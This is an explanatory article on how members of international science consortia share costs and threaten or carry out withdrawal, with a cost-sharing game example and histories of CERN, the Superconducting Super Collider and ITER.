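# Withdrawal, cost-sharing disputes and defection in international science and technology consortia

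## What partners in a joint project owe one another, and what leaving costs

An international science or technology consortium is a project that several governments, or firms with government backing, jointly fund and control under an agreement. Governments have used consortia since the 1950s to build particle accelerators, satellites, airliners, fighter aircraft and a space station, and seven partners are now building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The agreement sets what each member pays, what it gets back in contracts, access and votes, and usually how it may leave. Some members leave, and others threaten to. When a member leaves, the rest must cover its share, find a new partner or build something smaller.

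### Why governments share a project

Partners share costs mostly because they cannot, or will not, pay alone. The OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), which draws on surveys of facility managers and public funders, reports that new facilities routinely cost billions of euros to build, followed by decades of operating costs. Many funders said they were reaching a funding ceiling.

Governments can usually buy arms from the United States instead of developing them jointly. In *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, Heuninckx (2008) argued that for something as expensive as a fighter, collaboration is the only way most European states can both shape the design and afford the result. Another benefit he listed is that partners press one another not to cut orders or pull out, whereas a government can more easily cancel a purely national programme.

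Developing equipment jointly can cost more in total than developing it alone. The UK National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) found five military programmes for which officials had estimated the development cost of both a joint and a national version. The joint version came to 141 or 143 per cent of the national cost with two partners, 161 or 179 per cent with three, and 196 per cent with four (the Eurofighter). A partner can still save money, since a quarter of a bill nearly twice as large is about half of what it would have paid alone. However, there are only five cases, and the estimates for the national versions can't be checked because those versions were never built.

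### Three ways of paying

An assessed contribution is a payment fixed by a formula, usually based on national income. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile, both use this system. The money goes into a central budget, and the OECD says this arrangement gives ESO financial stability and lets its managers respond quickly when a project's costs rise. The weakness is that national income measures what a member can afford, which may differ greatly from what the project is worth to it. Without a formula, members have to bargain over shares, and the host typically pays a premium. Germany, which hosts the European XFEL, an X-ray laser, covered 58 per cent of its construction costs.

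Members can also make in-kind contributions, which are hardware, services or staff instead of money. ITER's members provide 80 to 90 per cent of their contributions in this form. Governments like it because they spend the money at home and their own engineers learn to make the components. But somebody has to fit the pieces together, and a promised piece may come late or never. Managers of the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility, told the OECD that an in-kind share of 35 per cent was just about manageable. In-kind contributions also make a withdrawal harder to repair, because any member can replace missing money but only one factory may be able to make a missing magnet.

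Defence and space projects most often tie a member's payment to its workshare, the part of the design and production work that goes to its industry. A country that pays 30 per cent of the cost gets 30 per cent of the work. Defence officials call this principle *juste retour*, and the European Space Agency calls its version geographical return. The principle makes a contribution much easier to defend at home, but it also splits work among factories for reasons other than cost. Consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that joint programmes achieve about half the economies of scale of national ones. A quarter of a century later, CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, still blames *juste retour* for joint procurement that fails to deliver the expected savings.

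Tying work to payment also means that one member's change of plan reopens every member's share of the work. When Germany cut its order for the Tornado strike aircraft by 98, Britain's share rose from 42.5 to 47.7 per cent. Guarantees to existing members can also make it harder to find new ones. The large members of the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope project, secured a minimum return of 70 per cent in procurement, and the OECD warns that it is hard to recruit a partner to fill a funding gap when the contracts have already been allocated.

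Partners often pay for influence as well as for work. Britain wanted 316 TRACER armoured vehicles and the United States wanted at least 1,000, but Britain paid half the cost of the definition phase to keep an equal say, according to the National Audit Office.

### What an exit clause can contain

An exit clause is the treaty article that sets when a member may leave, how much notice it must give and what it still owes after leaving. The ITER agreement, printed in full in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006), has a fairly complete one.

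Under the ITER agreement, no party may give notice of withdrawal during the first ten years, and the host may not withdraw at all. The treaty counts those years from its entry into force and mentions no construction milestone, so the lock-in can end before construction is finished, although the OECD describes it as a "non-quitting" clause for the construction phase. Other projects set similar or shorter terms. The OECD reports minimum funding commitments of ten years at ESO and five years for projects that take the form of a European Research Infrastructure Consortium, a legal status under EU law.

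Partners also owe one another notice before they leave. An ITER member's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gave notice, so the others have between one and two years to adjust. By contrast, the provisional arrangement that the same parties made for the months before ratification, available in the legal database Lexaris, let a party leave on only 120 days' written notice.

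The debts that survive departure probably do the most to discourage members from leaving. A member that leaves ITER still owes its contribution to the construction cost, and if it leaves during operation, it also owes its agreed share of decommissioning. Leaving therefore saves it little except future running costs. The departing member also keeps the rights it acquired before it left, which seem to include its licences to use technology that the other members developed.

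The agreement has no court to settle disputes. Members in dispute must consult and may ask for mediation, but arbitration happens only if they agree to it. The OECD says that even a "legally binding" clause may mean little between governments when nobody can enforce it, and suggests that partners agree in advance exactly what they will do if one of them wants to leave.

### Withdrawal, near-withdrawal and defection

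Withdrawal is a member's formal departure from a project or one of its programmes. It differs from suspension and expulsion because the member chooses it. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview about a book on exits from international organisations, makes the same distinction.

A near-withdrawal is a departure that a government announced or seriously considered but that did not take effect. UNU-CPR, the United Nations University's policy research centre, notes in presenting the same book that powerful states may use exit to obtain changes in an organisation. A member that announces its departure, secures a lower contribution and stays has changed the project more than a small member that leaves quietly.

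Defection means failing to deliver what was promised, or leaving to build a rival, whether or not the rules allow it. A partner can defect and remain a member in good standing. In 1993 Germany cut its requirement for COBRA, an artillery-locating radar it was buying with partners, from 28 systems to 5. The National Audit Office reports that unit production cost rose by 25 per cent, which made the radar unaffordable for every partner, and that the renegotiation and new national approvals took 42 months. Germany stayed in the programme, but its cut affected the other partners much as leaving would have.

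### When a division of the bill holds

Whether a member stays depends largely on its outside option, the best it can do without the project, alone or with some of the other partners. Game theorists say that a division of costs and benefits is in the core if no member or group of members would do better on its own.

In this example, three partners, A, B and C, value a facility at 70, 40 and 25, and a country outside the project gets no use of it. The facility costs 60 if one country builds it, 80 if two do and 100 if three do, because each added partner brings duplicated work and slower decisions. The two- and three-partner costs are 133 and 167 per cent of the cost to a single builder. These ratios are close to the British estimates, though the two-partner figure is slightly low. The last two columns show what happens if every cost rises by 30 per cent.

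| Who builds | Combined value | Cost | Gain | Cost after the rise | Gain after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 70 | 60 | 10 | 78 | −8 |
| B alone | 40 | 60 | −20 | 78 | −38 |
| C alone | 25 | 60 | −35 | 78 | −53 |
| A and B | 110 | 80 | 30 | 104 | 6 |
| A and C | 95 | 80 | 15 | 104 | −9 |
| B and C | 65 | 80 | −15 | 104 | −39 |
| All three | 135 | 100 | 35 | 130 | 5 |

A group with a negative figure would simply not build, so its outside option is zero. A division of the bill lies in the core if the payments add up to the full cost and if, for every group,

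combined value − combined payments ≥ the group's own gain from the table, or zero if that is negative.

At the original prices, all three together gain 35, more than any smaller group, but an equal split of the cost would still make C leave. Each would pay 33.3, which is 8.3 more than the facility is worth to C. If A and B then split their bill of 80 equally, B would pay 40 for something it values at 40, so it would gain nothing by staying.

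If C has to pay more than 25, it would rather have nothing. If it pays less than 20, A and B will object, because together they would pay more than 80, and they can build without C for 80. C's payment must therefore be between 20 and 25. By the same reasoning, B must pay between 20 and 40 and A between 35 and 60. Any three payments within these limits that add up to 100 will keep all three partners in the project. For example, if A pays 48, B 30 and C 22, they gain 22, 10 and 3 respectively. A and B then gain 32 together, compared with the 30 they could gain as a pair. A formula based on national income may not produce a figure for C between 20 and 25.

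Cost overruns need not come from the partnership itself. Across the joint development programmes in its census, the National Audit Office attributed only 2 per cent of a net overrun of £1.3 billion to co-operation. If costs in the example rise by 30 per cent, to 78, 104 and 130, the core becomes empty. No division of the bill keeps all three partners in willingly, even though the project is still worth more than it costs. A and B gain 6 as a pair, but the three together gain only 5, because C brings 25 of value and adds 26 to the bill. C will leave if it is charged more than 25, and A and B would rather go ahead without it if it is charged less than 26.

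An exit fee, which a member must pay to leave, can hold a consortium together. Suppose C's bill is 26. Staying costs C a net 1, so any fee above 1 makes staying cheaper than leaving. C stays, though unwillingly, and A and B pay 104, the same as they would have paid as a pair. On these numbers the group as a whole would be better off by 1 if C left, so the fee preserves a membership that is no longer worthwhile. The fee is useful at signing, when nobody knows the final cost and A and B will not start on a design for three if C can leave at the first bad estimate. But C can foresee all this, and a heavy fee may keep it from joining.

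Leaving can damage a state's reputation even when no treaty sets a penalty. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) report that withdrawal from an international organisation is associated with worse perceptions of political risk and lower investor confidence, and that other states become less likely to sign treaties with the leaver. Material losses, which they tested on economic organisations, were limited on average. They expected this, partly because states choose when to leave, and those facing the largest losses tend to stay. The average for leavers is therefore a poor guide to what the states that stayed would have lost by leaving. An exit fee at least gives the remaining partners money, whereas damage to the leaver's reputation does not help them fund the missing component.

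### Once building has begun

Sunk cost is money already spent that a partner cannot recover by leaving, and it changes how every partner weighs staying against leaving. Suppose the 30 per cent rise comes to light when C has paid most of its share. C now compares only the remaining instalments with the benefit, all of which is still to come, so it will probably stay, even at a total price that would have kept it from joining. This also weakens C's bargaining position, because the others can ask for more, and C will do better to pay as long as the new demand is below what the finished facility is worth to it.

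The calculation changes for A and B too. Their alternative is now to finish without C, and how hard that would be depends on what C was supplying. If C was supplying cash and most of it has arrived, they can now easily do without C. If only C's industry can make a component they need, C may be able to get a better deal than it could have at the start. A clause like ITER's, under which a member still owes its construction debts after leaving, brings part of this effect forward. A member that expects to honour the clause has in effect spent its construction money on the day the treaty binds it.

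### What the example leaves out

In practice, the values of 70, 40 and 25 are not fixed. A new government may value the same facility differently even if none of the project's figures have changed. The benefits are also uncertain, especially for a laboratory, because nobody knows at the signing what it will discover. Partners can disagree in good faith about whether it is worth 25 or 40. Open science weakens the assumption that outsiders get nothing, because a country that has left can still read the published results.

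Ministries do these sums rather than the nation as a whole, and each has its own budget. A science ministry may have to pay the whole subscription while the industry ministry welcomes the contracts and the foreign ministry gets the diplomatic credit. The OECD notes that 38 ministries in South Korea are involved in research and development, and that large investments need agreement across several of them. In most of the countries it surveyed, a cabinet or parliament makes the final decision on a very large facility. The National Audit Office examined seventeen British decisions on joint defence programmes. Ministers from several departments took more than half of these collectively, and they could give weight to aims that the defence ministry's own assessment did not put first. The 25 that C attaches to the project results from this kind of argument between ministries, and a reshuffle or a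 tight budget can reopen it.

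## CERN: members that left or nearly left

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN's founding treaty, makes leaving much easier than the ITER agreement does. It barred withdrawal only for the first seven years after it came into force in September 1954. Members can now leave by giving written notice, and their membership ends at the close of the following financial year. The Convention lists no debts that a former member must keep paying. Even so, few members have left. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1968, though Spain rejoined in 1983. Britain and Austria came close to leaving.

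### The Convention's rules

Each member state has one vote on the CERN Council, which sets the scale of contributions every three years by a two-thirds majority of all members. The scale is based on each state's average net national income over the latest three years for which figures exist. The Council can cap the percentage that any one state pays towards a programme, and any state taking part in that programme can then veto a change to the cap. The Council can also adjust a state's contribution for "special circumstances", which include a low national income per head.

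*Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, published by the Dutch legal database Lawreader, includes the founding scale, under which Britain and France each paid 23.84 per cent. Together they paid nearly half the costs and had two of the twelve votes. By 2025, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, Germany paid 20.8 per cent, Britain 15.1, France 12.8 and Austria 2.2. If the remaining members covered a lost share in proportion to their own, Britain's departure would raise each one's contribution by about 18 per cent, and Austria's by about 2 per cent.

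A member can also stay in CERN without joining all of its programmes. Under the Convention as amended in 1971, each state chooses which programmes to join, but it must take part in at least one within CERN's basic programme. In *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s*, a preliminary history of one CERN accelerator, Pestre (1992) traces this freedom to the original Convention. He considers it essential to how CERN worked because it kept one or two reluctant states from blocking a machine that the others wanted.

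For any programme, the Council can set a minimum period of participation and a limit on spending during that period. Any participating state can then block a change to either by voting against it. The minimum period protects the other partners from an early exit. With the spending limit, a state in the position of partner C in the earlier example would know roughly the most it could owe before it was free to leave.

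States that join CERN late, or join a programme already under way, must make a special contribution towards past construction costs. CERN uses the money to reduce the other members' payments. Without this rule, a government could save money by waiting to join until other states had built the machine.

### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia needed help with its dues from the beginning. Eight of the founding states offered to pay part of the Yugoslav and Greek contributions until the end of 1956, which would cut Yugoslavia's share from 1.93 to 0.65 per cent. The Convention bound its members for seven years, and the offer covered little more than two of them.

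Yugoslavia struggled to pay its yearly contributions, according to CERN's *Yugoslavia quits*. It gave informal notice in May 1961 and formal notice on 29 September, seven years to the day after the Convention came into force, so it evidently left as soon as it could. It planned to leave at the end of 1961, although the Convention's notice period ran to the end of 1962. CERN Courier's *Serbia becomes CERN Member State* (2019) also dates the departure to 1961, so the other members apparently did not hold it to the final year. CERN's account records no final request for lower dues. No other member followed, not even Greece, which had received the same offer of help. Two of Yugoslavia's successor states have since joined, Serbia in 2019 and Slovenia in 2025.

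Spain, which joined CERN in January 1961, asked for lower dues and got them for three years. CERN's *Spain quits* gives the reductions as 50 per cent for 1964, 35 per cent for 1965 and 20 per cent for 1966, which add up to about one full year's payment. The shrinking reductions look like a plan to bring Spain back to its full share. But in September 1966 the Spanish government asked for a further cut of 35 per cent from 1967 onwards, and CERN's finance committee refused.

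Spain then gave notice of withdrawal. In 1968 it asked the Council to suspend the notice while it looked for a way to stay, and in June 1969 it wrote that it had found none. The withdrawal took effect retroactively, from 31 December 1968. Some accounts give 1969, perhaps because of that letter.

Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reported that Spain had left because it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for the Super Proton Synchrotron. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Council approved that accelerator only in 1971 and Spain could have declined to join the programme. In 1968 CERN was building an earlier machine, the Intersecting Storage Rings. But concern about a rising budget is consistent with the timing of Spain's return. When Spain applied to rejoin in 1982, CERN had fixed its budget in real terms for four years while it built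 its next machine, the Large Electron–Positron collider. Spain rejoined in 1983 and, according to CERN's *Spain rejoins*, created a special national programme for particle physics that year. By 2025 it was the fifth-largest contributor, at 6.8 per cent.

No member followed Spain out of CERN. In the same year, however, Britain refused to pay for the next accelerator.

### Britain and the 300 GeV accelerator

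In the 1960s European physicists wanted CERN to build a 300 GeV proton synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator with more than ten times the energy of CERN's existing one. They expected to put it in a second laboratory on a new site, and nine governments offered sites.

At the Council meeting of June 1968, Britain announced that it would not take part in the 300 GeV accelerator project. Hansard (1968), the official record of the British Parliament, reproduces the statement. The government had worried about the balance between high-energy physics and other sciences and about the recent devaluation of sterling. It decided that its other commitments ruled out the expense, against the advice of the Science Research Council and the Council for Scientific Policy. In Hansard's *300 GeV nuclear accelerator*, the minister Shirley Williams added that physicists had suggested paying for the project by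 spending less on older accelerators, but had assumed a British site, which looked unlikely.

Britain declined to join a programme rather than withdrawing from one. It went on paying for the rest of CERN and asked for no concession. Britain paid about a quarter of CERN's budget, and the remaining states did not want to pay more to cover its absence, so CERN's planners cut the project by 25 per cent, from 1,776 to 1,335 million Swiss francs. Pestre cites letters suggesting that British diplomats urged Germany to refuse as well, but by the autumn of 1968 both Germany and Italy had agreed to take part.

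Germany, though a participant, then damaged the plan more than Britain had by staying out. In December 1969 the German cabinet confirmed that it would join but said it would reconsider if the others did not choose Drensteinfurt, the German site. In January 1970, days before ministers from the six participating countries were to settle the matter, Germany asked for a postponement. The meeting never took place, and the plan collapsed.

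John Adams, the project's director, responded by redesigning the machine to fit beside CERN's existing laboratory and use its equipment. He put the additional cost at about 750 million francs, roughly half as much as the previous plan. He also proposed a single budget for the old and new work, growing by about 4 per cent a year, which he thought every member might accept. The redesign removed the need to choose a new site, so Germany no longer had a reason to hold out.

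Britain decided to join the accelerator programme, and in December 1970 Margaret Thatcher, then education secretary, told Parliament that the money would come from the existing science budget (Hansard, 1970). The Council approved the accelerator the following year. Britain had joined before the programme began, so it should not have owed the special contribution for latecomers. The project had become much cheaper during the two and a half years Britain waited, but mostly because of the quarrel over the site, with British bargaining playing little part.

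### The Kendrew review

In the 1980s the British government questioned whether to stay in CERN. Ministers told Parliament that a committee under John Kendrew of Oxford University had advised Britain to remain beyond 1989 only at a significantly lower cost, and to cut its subscription by 25 per cent by 1991. The committee reported in 1985 (Hansard, 1985).

Extracts in Physics Today's *Report praises field but suggests slow-down* show that the committee admired the physics but objected to its cost. Particle physics' share of the Science and Engineering Research Council's budget had fallen from 33 to 20 per cent in ten years, but universities complained that the research councils were rejecting first-rate proposals in other fields. The committee thought CERN could get replacement money from a wider group of countries if it built the next large machine. If the United States built its planned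 giant collider instead, the committee expected European governments to want to move funds there anyway.

CERN's managers doubted that new partners could join by 1991. Chris Llewellyn Smith, a British physicist who later became CERN's director general, told Physics Today that CERN could not absorb a 25 per cent cut and remain a world-class laboratory. He also thought the recommendations would damage Britain's credibility as a partner in science generally.

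The committee had limited the threat from the start by assuming that Britain could not reasonably leave before CERN finished building LEP, which it expected in December 1989. That left four years for bargaining. George Walden, the minister responsible, had consulted nine ministers from other member states by the end of 1985. In February 1986 the Council unanimously agreed to a British proposal for an independent review of CERN. According to Hansard (1986), Britain had the reviewers examine funding levels ranging from no change to a 25 per cent cut.

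The French physicist Anatole Abragam led the review. Turney reported in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that the review's interim findings criticised CERN's management, accounting and personnel policies but identified no cash savings that would persuade Britain to stay. The Council nevertheless offered early retirement, which 230 employees took, and planned to reduce the staff to 2,950 by the end of 1996. It also agreed on a new method of calculating contributions that would lower Britain's dues in the near term, mainly at Italy's expense (Physics Today, January 1989).

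Britain wanted the new method to begin in 1989, and during 1988 it delayed its decision on membership until the other members agreed on a date. They settled on 1990, but Britain announced in December 1988 that it would stay. Kenneth Baker, the education secretary, said that CERN had made sufficient progress on the reforms but still had more to do to reduce the cost to members (Hansard, 1988). Neither Baker nor Physics Today reported a 25 per cent cut.

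Britain obtained a smaller share of the bill and a smaller staff at CERN, and no other member threatened to leave. The savings alone probably do not explain why Britain stayed. LEP was nearly complete, and Britain had been paying for it for years. If it had left at the end of 1989, it would have given up full membership just as the experiments began. Walden had also told Parliament that the government gave European collaboration the highest priority, which must have made the threat to leave less convincing.

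### Germany, Britain and the Large Hadron Collider

When CERN sought approval for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1994, Germany and Britain bargained by withholding their votes but did not threaten to leave. CERN estimated that the LHC would cost it 2,660 million Swiss francs. It expected to be about 500 million francs short of what it needed to finish by 2002, and hoped that non-member countries or the host states, France and Switzerland, would supply the difference.

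At the June Council meeting, 17 of the 19 members voted in favour, five of them subject to confirmation by their governments. Germany and Britain were not ready to approve because they first wanted a special contribution from the hosts, a minister told the Lords (Hansard, 1994). The British government argued that a host normally pays 10 per cent of the cost of such a facility in return for the benefits of having it. France had made a formal offer by October, but Britain and Germany were still asking for more in November.

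The Council approved the LHC by consensus on 16 December. Europhysics News (1995) lists the terms. The hosts would contribute about 200 million francs, or 7.5 per cent of CERN's original estimate. Members' contributions would not rise with inflation for three years, and would then rise by only 1 per cent a year. Germany kept the discount it had received after unification, which held its share at 22.5 per cent until the end of 1998. Future financial decisions would need a double majority rather than just a majority of states.

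The other members got their collider, but on a slower schedule. With a constant budget and no outside money, CERN would run it at 10 TeV in 2004 and reach the full 14 TeV only in 2008. If a 1997 review found enough money from non-members, CERN could build the full machine by 2004. Germany and Britain had won much of what they wanted without giving notice of withdrawal. Perhaps a large contributor rarely needs to threaten to leave when the other members want its money for a new project.

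### Austria in 2009

Austria had much less to bargain with. On 7 May 2009 its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave, months before the LHC was to begin its experiments. Austria supplied 2.2 per cent of CERN's budget, which his ministry put at €16 million a year and most news reports at €20 million. This was a small sum for CERN, but it was 70 per cent of what Austria spent on international cooperation in the natural sciences. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) reports that Hahn wanted to spend the money on research grants and on joining five smaller international projects, among them the European Southern Observatory and the X-ray laser in Hamburg.

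Hahn did not ask CERN for lower dues, and a spokesman said that talks with the laboratory would only be about limiting the damage. Hahn expected Austrian physicists to keep some access. In *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009), he called the exit a "pause" and noted that some 30 states worked with CERN without being members. A small member can therefore stop paying the subscription and still send some scientists, although it gives up its vote. Austrian physicists thought this was a bad trade. Christian Fabjan, head of the country's Institute of High Energy Physics, predicted that without a strong connection to CERN, Austrian particle physics would fade away within five to ten years.

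Austria reversed its decision after eleven days. A petition organised by opponents had gathered more than 32,000 signatures by the time *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009) reported the reversal. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, a Social Democrat, said that his party's ministers would not support withdrawal. The cabinet had to be unanimous, so this ended the plan. Austria obtained nothing from CERN, and no other member followed it.

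Hahn was comparing Austria's CERN subscription with five others that he could buy with the same money, so CERN could lose the comparison without getting any worse. Considering CERN alone, it was a strange time to leave, because Austria had already paid its contribution to building the LHC and most of the scientific return was still to come.

### Paying for the next collider

CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, whose first phase would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. When Swissinfo's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* appeared in May 2026, CERN expected members' contributions to cover half of this. Private donors had committed €860 million, and the director general, Mark Thomson, hoped for €3 billion from the European Union. That would leave a gap of roughly 4 billion francs, or about 7 billion without the EU money.

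Germany, still the largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to funding it from the EU's long-term budget, to which it also contributes. As in 1994, it is disputing who should pay but not threatening to leave. Britain wants to cut its funding for particle physics programmes by 30 per cent, and Swissinfo reports that this endangers a planned experiment on the upgraded LHC. A government can make such a cut and keep its seat on the Council, so the Convention's notice period does not protect the other partners against it.

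CERN hopes to raise some of the missing money from non-members, but they look less dependable than they did in the 1990s. CERN has ended its cooperation with Russia, and the Trump administration has repeatedly cut American science programmes. But China has put off a decision on its own rival collider until 2030 and expressed interest in joining CERN's. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reported in late October that CERN still faced difficult funding negotiations.

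## The Superconducting Super Collider and ITER: finding partners and keeping them

CERN obtained commitments from Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States before its Council approved the full-energy LHC in 1996, according to Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb's history of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), the LHC's American rival. The United States, by contrast, chose the SSC's site and design and started work before any large partner had agreed to pay, and Congress cancelled the project in 1993. ITER was a joint project from the start. The United States left it in 1998, before construction, but the other partners continued and the United States later rejoined.

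### What Washington counted on

The SSC would have collided protons at 40 TeV, nearly three times the LHC's design energy, in an 87-kilometre ring south of Dallas. Between 1976 and 1983 physicists had discussed a world accelerator that many countries would build together, and the SSC's design came out of the same workshops. But the Reagan administration backed the SSC to restore American leadership in the field. Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argues that this aim also determined the machine's size, because a 20 TeV collider would have been too close to what CERN could build in its LEP tunnel.

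*Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (Rezendes, 1993) is testimony to a House subcommittee on how the collider's cost estimate had grown. Rezendes testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. His figures include expected inflation.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
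| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| June 1993 | more than $11 billion | about the end of 2002 |

The first increase came largely from the design. Raddick reported for the American Physical Society that the designers widened the magnet opening for the beams after the Energy Department sent its proposals to Congress. By late 1989 it was clear that the designers needed roughly $2 billion more to be confident of reaching the intended collision rate. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, suggested lowering the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, but nearly everyone else insisted on 40 TeV.

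Omissions and delay explain most of the second increase. The 1991 estimate left out $1.2 billion in costs, including $543 million for the particle detectors. The Clinton administration then proposed to spend less each year and finish three years later, which would add at least another $1.6 billion.

Under the 1991 plan the federal government would pay $5.6 billion, Texas $875 million and foreign governments $1.7 billion. No foreign government had agreed to the $1.7 billion. The Energy Department had decided that about a third of the money should come from outside the federal budget, then subtracted what Texas had offered.

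### What other countries pledged

By the end of September 1992 the Energy Department had recorded foreign contributions of about $15 million, less than 1 per cent of its goal. The GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) reports that the department paid Russian and Chinese laboratories up to half of what it expected the same components to cost in the United States, and counted the difference as a contribution. Russian laboratories agreed to do work valued at $14.8 million for $5.6 million, so the department credited Russia with about $9 million. Only India's share, $1 million worth of magnets, was free. India had pledged $50 million, but its laboratories had not yet signed agreements for the rest.

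The discounts saved money, but a laboratory that sells magnets cheaply has not agreed to pay part of an overrun, as a partner would. The sums were also small, and would have totalled about $150 million even if Russia and China had done all the work under discussion and India had honoured its whole pledge.

South Korea offered 240 person-years of scientific and technical staff, which the department valued at $30 million. The Koreans wanted to train their scientists and engineers, but the department wanted hardware and proposed that Korea donate a set of booster magnets worth $40 million to $50 million. Korean companies said they might give a prototype if the department paid them for the production magnets or guaranteed them a chance to bid. The department refused both conditions, and by November 1992 the talks had stalled. The department had not opened negotiations with Canada.

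Officials thought that all countries other than Japan could provide $500 million at most. They therefore needed more than $1 billion from Japan.

### Why Europe and Japan held back

Europe already had CERN, whose director general, Herwig Schopper, told a House committee during the Reagan years that Europe had little money to spare for science (Lloyd, *Europe Balks At Support For Collider*). He favoured building a smaller proton collider in the LEP tunnel, a proposal that later became the LHC. By contributing to the SSC, Europe would have been funding a competitor to its own next machine.

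The choice of site gave other governments another reason for doubt. The Energy Department chose Waxahachie, Texas, from 43 bids, according to *Tunnel Visions*, a review of the history by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb in Physics Today. New York had proposed a site along the Canadian border in 1987, but David Goldston, a congressional aide at the time, recalled that the department never seriously considered it, which he took as a sign that the department was not really interested in foreign participation. *Tunnel Visions* estimates that building at a new site cost about $2 billion more than building next to Fermilab, the existing accelerator laboratory near Chicago.

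The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S. Experience in International Collaboration* (1995), written for Congress, concluded that the United States had looked for partners well after making the key engineering decisions. By then a partner could do little more than choose which components to supply. American laboratories also had a long-standing policy of admitting foreign physicists, so Japanese researchers could probably expect to use the SSC even if their government did not help build it. Japan's outside option, in the terms of the earlier example, was therefore worth much more than zero.

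Washington eventually offered Japan a share in control. By the autumn of 1991 it had proposed making Japan a co-owner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Is Cool to Collider Financing Idea*. Japanese newspapers reported that Washington wanted up to $1.6 billion, and an education ministry official called that amount "almost impossible". In December the energy secretary, James Watkins, went to Tokyo and asked for about $1.25 billion in equipment and no cash. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan to Receive New Collider Pitch* (1991) reports that the equipment might be one of the collider's two magnet rings, which Japanese companies would build in Japan, and that Watkins promised "full partnership" in return.

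The newspaper later reported that President Bush appealed to the Japanese prime minister in January 1992. According to Raddick's account, which is based on a panel discussion among people involved, Bush never asked. The two governments did agree that month to set up a working group. Japanese officials told the GAO that they were studying the project's merits, its costs and whether it could become international rather than American. They also said that Japan would contribute only if both the administration and Congress strongly supported the SSC.

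But Congress was waiting for Japan. Malcolm Wallop, a senator who supported the collider, warned in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that it would be much harder to support the project the next year without firm foreign commitments. A Japanese pledge might have reduced the risk that Congress would cancel the SSC, but that risk gave Japan good reason not to make one. Neither side could bind itself first, because Congress voted on the money every year.

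In 1993 the Clinton administration ordered cuts to the space station without consulting Japan, a partner in the project. Two Japanese officials told the Los Angeles Times that this would damage the chances of Japanese help with the collider (*Japan Unhappy With Space Station Cutback*, 1993).

Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter in which the president would ask Japan for $1 billion. Riordan found memos from March 1993 in which Clinton's advisers recommended against sending it. The National Security Council objected strongly because the letter might suggest that Washington cared more about the SSC than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent it.

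### The cancellation

In 1989 the House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 to proceed with construction of the Super Collider. In June 1992 it voted 232 to 181 to stop, and the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Drop Costly Super Collider* (1992) attributed many of the votes to a new determination to reduce the federal deficit. The Senate saved the project that year. In June 1993 the House again voted to stop it, 280 to 150 (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The Senate voted 57 to 42 in September to keep building, and negotiators from the two chambers restored the money.

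In October the House held its position, voting 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to end the project, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The negotiators agreed on 21 October, and AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reports that they redirected the year's $640 million from construction to closing the site. The United States had spent about $2 billion and dug nearly 15 of the 54 miles of tunnel.

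The shortfall in foreign contributions accounted for little more than a third of the increase in the federal share of the Super Collider's cost. By 1993 the Energy Department was confident of only $400 million from abroad, which left a shortfall of $1.3 billion. Delay added at least $1.6 billion, and federal agencies would also have to pay about $600 million of the costs left out in 1991. These two increases would have raised the federal share from $5.6 billion to about $7.8 billion even if all the foreign money had arrived. The foreign shortfall raised it to $9.1 billion.

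A large Japanese pledge could have helped beyond its cash value by convincing the House that other countries wanted the machine. Riordan thinks it might have saved the project. But about 70 members would have had to change sides in the last House vote, and many had other objections. Physicists in other fields had complained publicly about the cost, and the project had a reputation for poor management. The lack of partners probably hastened the cancellation more than it caused it.

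After the cancellation, the United States turned to CERN. In 1995 the Energy Department was expected to recommend contributing roughly $40 million a year to the LHC for a decade. With the United States as an outside contributor, American physicists could get access to the next large collider for about $400 million, a small fraction of the cost of completing the SSC.

### Why the United States left ITER

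No single country owned ITER. The United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union had worked together on plans for a large fusion experiment since 1979, and on ITER since 1988. ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets confine a plasma, an extremely hot gas, so that atomic nuclei can fuse. In 1992 the partners, with Russia replacing the Soviet Union, began an engineering design and planned to start construction in July 1998.

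*The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* urging U.S. participation in construction, breaks down the estimated cost of building ITER. Components would cost $6 billion, buildings and site facilities $1.3 billion, engineering and management $1.16 billion, and component testing $250 million. An allowance for uncertainty brought the total to about $10 billion in 1995 dollars, and operating the machine would cost another $500 million a year.

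The United States had the largest economy of the four partners but spent only about $230 million a year on fusion research, compared with $600 million in Europe and $400 million in Japan. The US fusion budget had fallen from a peak of about $600 million in the late 1970s, and Congress had twice rejected proposals for a new American tokamak in the previous decade.

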